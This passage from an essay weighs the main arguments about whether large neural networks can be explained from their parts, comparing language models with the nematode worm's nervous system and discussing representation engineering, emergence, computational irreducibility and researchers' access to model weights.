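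The claim that more parts make a network harder to understand is also doubtful. Byrnes cites the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms. Biologists know its wiring but still cannot fully explain it after decades of work. If 30 neurons can be this hard to explain, the number of neurons is probably not the main obstacle.

Another of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the components, apparently including electromagnetic effects, so it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. An artificial network's output, by contrast, depends only on its weights, its input and the arithmetic the computer performs.

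A large network may also contain many repeated patterns. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers therefore don't need to examine every parameter. They recommend borrowing biologists' strategies for discovering mechanisms. These include breaking a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform each one, intervening on those parts and building the system up again.

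Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The group found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back to the input. To check that these neurons were not detecting particular curved objects, the group tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One member then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

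The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but Olah's group could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook consider rebuilding the circuit a severe test of that description, because a wrong description would probably have failed. Worm modellers usually have to fit the missing numbers to the behaviour they want, so reproducing that behaviour is much weaker evidence that their account is right.

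Larger models still take more work to explain. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit in a small model built to be easy to interpret, and a large model must contain a huge number of circuits. AI agents can now do some of this work, and Tigges and colleagues had them describe neurons. But if the circuits interact in ways that nobody can describe briefly, cataloguing more circuits will not be enough to explain the model.

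### The argument from emergence

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should interpret large AI models from the top down because the models are complex systems. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections, and they show emergent properties that a few of those parts alone would not. Scientists usually study complex systems at a higher level than their individual parts. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

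They favour representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic objects of study. In a simple version, researchers record a layer's activity **x** while the model processes honest and dishonest statements, and then subtract one average from the other:

**v** = (average **x** for honest statements) − (average **x** for dishonest statements)

They calculate **v** · **x** to measure how honest a new activity **x** looks. They try to make the model more honest by replacing **x** with **x** + *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Suppose two neurons average (3, 1) on honest statements and (1, 1) on dishonest ones. Then **v**, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). With *α* = 0.5, an activity of (2, 4) becomes (3, 4).

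Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. Researchers didn't need to know what produced the patterns or how later layers used them. But they may misidentify a pattern. For example, if the honest statements happened to be shorter than the dishonest ones, **v** might partly represent length, and the researchers might not notice until they tried the method on new text.

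Emergence alone is not a reason to give up on explaining a system by its parts. Biologists have used the worm's parts to explain some weakly emergent behaviour, such as why a turning worm ignores a touch. Supporters of mechanistic interpretability also describe AI models as emergent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word for internal mechanisms that develop during training without anyone designing them.

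The comparison with the weather supports the top-down approach less than it first appears to. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but they still explain the weather by how larger parts interact. Their computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them.

Forecasters can ignore the molecules because the differences between them average out. If *N* independent contributions are of similar size, the relative variation in their total is proportional to

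1/√*N*

which is 1% for 10,000 contributions and one part in 10 billion for 10²⁰. Many of the worm's neurons are not interchangeable in this way. Silencing the two AVA neurons stops a crawling worm from reversing at all. Single neurons usually matter less in a language model, where Shone and Dunlap found that researchers often have to change many to make the model get a fact wrong. But the model's features are not interchangeable either, since replacing Texas with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

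Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger objection is that a bottom-up explanation would be too long to use. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph short enough to keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a summary that short captured what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly argues that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

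This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph account of a whole model. But people can use a very long explanation if each question requires only a small part of it, as an engineer can fix a fault in a large program without reading all the code. So the number of parts a typical question requires matters more than the total length. Lindsey and colleagues needed only a few groups of features to explain the main steps of the Dallas answer, though they left much of the computation unexplained. If most questions involve thousands of neurons that interact in complicated ways, Hendrycks and Hiscott will be right in practice.

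They also warn that a short explanation will miss unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An account that is correct for 99.9% of a million requests is wrong for 1,000 of them. This is a serious problem for bottom-up explanations, but representation engineering has it too, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary. A developer can correct a model's behaviour without explaining it, but still needs a reason to think the correction will work in untested cases.

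Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that organisation matters more than individual components. But bottom-up researchers also study how components interact, and backup components, which take over when others are removed, could explain at least some of this robustness.

The other is the field's record. In one study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear theme until the researchers tried a different set of sentences. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, but these are weaker evidence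 because they do not try to identify a mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", which overlooks the adding network and the curve detectors. But both are much simpler than a language model, and scepticism about large models was reasonable in May 2025, before researchers published the work on weight-sparse models and the newer studies of neurons.

The worm provides some support for both approaches, since its collective cycle of activity and its single neurons each help us predict things the other does not. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss this kind of choice in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which is about how studying brains could make AI safer. They use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr, and think that no single level is likely to be enough.

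The simulated worms that steer toward salt show how the levels can differ:

| Level | Question | Answer for salt steering |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Reaching the saltiest place |
| Algorithmic | What procedure solves it? | Adjusting each turn according to how salt changes during a head swing |
| Implementation | How do the parts carry it out? | Signals pass from ASE through AIY and AIZ to SMB |

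Two of the successful circuits shared this algorithm but gave AIZ opposite responses to salt. The difference might not matter for predicting where an intact worm will go, but it would matter a great deal to someone who planned to activate AIZ.

### The argument from computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its later state faster than by running it step by step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day until then. By contrast, suppose a computer scrambles a number with a cryptographic function, scrambles the result, and repeats this a million times. As far as anyone knows, the only way to get the final number is to calculate all the others first.

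Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think that advanced AI systems, together with their surroundings, are probably irreducible. If so, no study of a system's parts could reliably predict what it will do, and the best way to find out would be to run it in the situation of interest. They usually compare AI with ecosystems, or with the Human Brain Project, a European programme that set out to simulate the human brain and fell far short. They accept that simplified models can sometimes make reliable predictions, but expect those predictions to be limited.

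Plausibly, nobody could predict every action of an AI agent over a long period. The agent's actions change its surroundings, which then affect what it does next, and small differences may grow. But some of a system's behavior can be predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can say exactly where a worm will be in ten minutes, but biologists can predict that stroking its head will usually make it back up. For safety, it might be enough to predict that an agent will not attempt a certain kind of action.

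People can also explain events they could not have predicted. An investigator who reruns a model after an incident may find the features that led to a harmful action, even if nobody could have foreseen the conversation where it happened. Conversely, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes the worry that AI tools will give neuroscientists models that predict well but are as mysterious as the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscientists increasingly rank models by how well they predict neural activity, while some machine-learning researchers have turned from prediction to explanation.

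The two goals need not conflict. Crook and Kästner distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and argue that even a model that is quite hard to understand can be useful in the second way. For example, if someone built an accurate simulation of the worm out of 302 trained networks, biologists could use it to try millions of ablations, and might discover how the worm steers before they understood any of the networks.

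An explanation can also tell us things that running a system cannot. Byrnes mentions the busy beaver problem, which concerns how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. When he wrote, nobody had settled it for programs with five states. Running such a program can show that it stops, but no amount of running can show that it will go on forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which required proving that many of the programs never stop. (Mathematicians know that no single method can do this for every program.)

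Testing an AI model has the same limitation. If a model recognises 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ (50,000¹⁰) possible inputs of just ten fragments, far too many to try. So if irreducibility prevents interpretability from providing strong guarantees, it also prevents testing from providing them.

Some explanations have already let researchers predict how a model would behave on inputs nobody had tested. Gao and colleagues worked out from their bracket circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They think nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests, but that it was easy to explain and predict once researchers had found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its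 written name. They agree with the critics that researchers will not be able to use interpretability to predict precisely all the effects of using a model in society.

### The argument from the wrong unit

An explanation in terms of neurons might fail because neurons are the wrong components. On this view, researchers should look for better components before giving up on bottom-up explanation.

One participant in *Charbel-Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* doubts that neurons are the basic variables of a network's computation. Part of the evidence is that networks often do well on new data even though they have more parameters than training examples. This suggests that the computation has fewer independent variables than the network has parameters. For instance, in

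*y* = *w*₁*w*₂*x*

the weights 2 and 3 give the same results as 1 and 6. There are two parameters, but only their product affects the output. Someone who tried to explain why *w*₁ is 2 in one network and 1 in another would be looking for a difference that has no effect.

Replacing neurons with features was an attempt to find better components, but the results have been mixed. The studies of Qwen models suggest that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. The best component may also differ from one part of a model to another, as Linsefors proposed.

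In the worm, the best unit of explanation depends on the behaviour. The neuron is a good unit for explaining touch. It is too large when a neuron keeps separate signals in separate branches, and perhaps too small for the cycle of activity that continues when AVA is silent. Sometimes the relevant unit is a combination of neurons. In *Not playing around*, a network with a single hidden neuron was enough to show that silencing one element at a time gives an inaccurate picture. The researchers developed a method for silencing combinations of elements and have since applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

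Kästner and Crook accept any structure with a function as a component, including a pattern spread over many neurons. They therefore count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, although its inventors presented it as an alternative. The dispute between top-down and bottom-up researchers is thus partly about words. The two groups still disagree about whether researchers need to know how such patterns arise and how the rest of the network uses them.

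If components are defined this broadly, no failure would count against the bottom-up approach, because its supporters could always say that the right components have yet to be found. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Researchers can limit the danger by saying in advance what a proposed set of components should achieve, such as predicting the effects of new interventions better than randomly chosen components do. Many sparse autoencoders have struggled to meet that standard. Kästner and Crook think that how far a network divides into components is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between networks. If several kinds of component failed such tests on the same behaviour, researchers could reasonably conclude that the behaviour does not divide up in any useful way.

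### The argument from access

The most important argument for optimism is that AI researchers have far better access to their networks than biologists have to the worm.

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah pointed out that AI researchers can read, record and edit everything in a network, and can also work on identical copies of it and build on each other's findings. For example, Olah and his collaborators all knew a certain neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector. A biologist who records an interesting neuron in an animal soon loses access to it, because the animal dies or the neuron changes.

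Researchers can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Everything in the resulting image is there because it increased the neuron's activity. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to whole heads, and if only an ear appears, it probably responds to ears. This helps researchers distinguish what a neuron detects from what often occurs alongside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that such images are often too abstract to interpret unless researchers select the clearest ones.

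Image networks often reuse the same weights at every position in an image, and language models similarly reuse theirs at every position in a text. Olah estimates that this reuse in image networks can reduce the number of distinct neurons in the early layers 10,000-fold or more. By a generous count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. In the worm, grouping similar neurons only reduces 302 neurons to 118 groups.

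Olah presented these as advantages to exploit and did not claim that they guarantee success. The other cases suggest they don't. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the processor, but standard neuroscience methods did not reveal how it was organised. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to a tiny network and found thousands of labelled circuits that fitted it. Researchers with complete access still have to decide what to measure and how to summarise the results.

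Access also varies among researchers. The developers of the strongest models have not released the weights, so only their own staff and invited researchers can run the experiments Olah described. Most outside researchers study smaller or older models and hope the results carry over.

The worm has its own advantages, including a small set of named neurons and simple behaviours that biologists can choose to study. AI researchers know exactly what a language model was trained to do, mainly to predict text, but this knowledge does not give them a list of the abilities it acquired during training.

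Biologists have also had 40 years to study the same wiring diagram, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and a catalogue of one model's features does not necessarily apply to the next. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, Nanda is pessimistic about the most ambitious goals partly because companies will be under pressure to deploy very capable models before researchers can understand them. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful that findings will transfer, because systems that solve the same difficult task efficiently may tend to develop similar mechanisms. The networks that do modular addition support this only in part, because they all place numbers on circles but may differ in how they add them.

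These likenesses and differences affect the arguments in different ways:

| | Worm | Large language model | Argument affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of connections | Contacts known, most signs and strengths inferred | Every weight known | Size, access |
| Number of parts | 302 neurons in 118 classes | Up to millions of neurons or features | Size |
| Origin | Evolution | Training | Emergence: nobody designed either to be understood |
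| Removing one part | Sometimes abolishes a behaviour | Often has little effect | Emergence |
| Repeating an experiment | Responses vary between trials | Developers can rerun it exactly | Irreducibility, access |
| Surroundings | Movement changes what the worm senses | An agent's actions change what it reads next | Irreducibility |
| Best component | Usually the neuron, sometimes a part of one or a group | Disputed | Wrong unit |
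| Identity of parts | Same named neurons in nearly every worm | Same in every copy, different in each new model | Access |

Kästner and Crook mention that developers have a further advantage over biologists, because they can change how they build a network to make it easier to study. Nobody can breed a worm whose neurons each do only one thing, for example. Gao and colleagues removed most of the connections in their networks to make them easier to study, though the resulting models take far more computation to run.

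Olah has also argued in the opposite direction, from language models to brains. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he told a conference of neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand brains either. People who argue from the worm's size assume that the worm is the easier case. It has fewer parts, but researchers have better access to those of a language model. The stomatogastric ganglion has only about 30 neurons and has still been hard to explain, which suggests that access matters more than the number of parts. Researchers had complete access to the adding network, but its task was simple, so its example is not evidence of how much access helps when the task is as varied as writing text.
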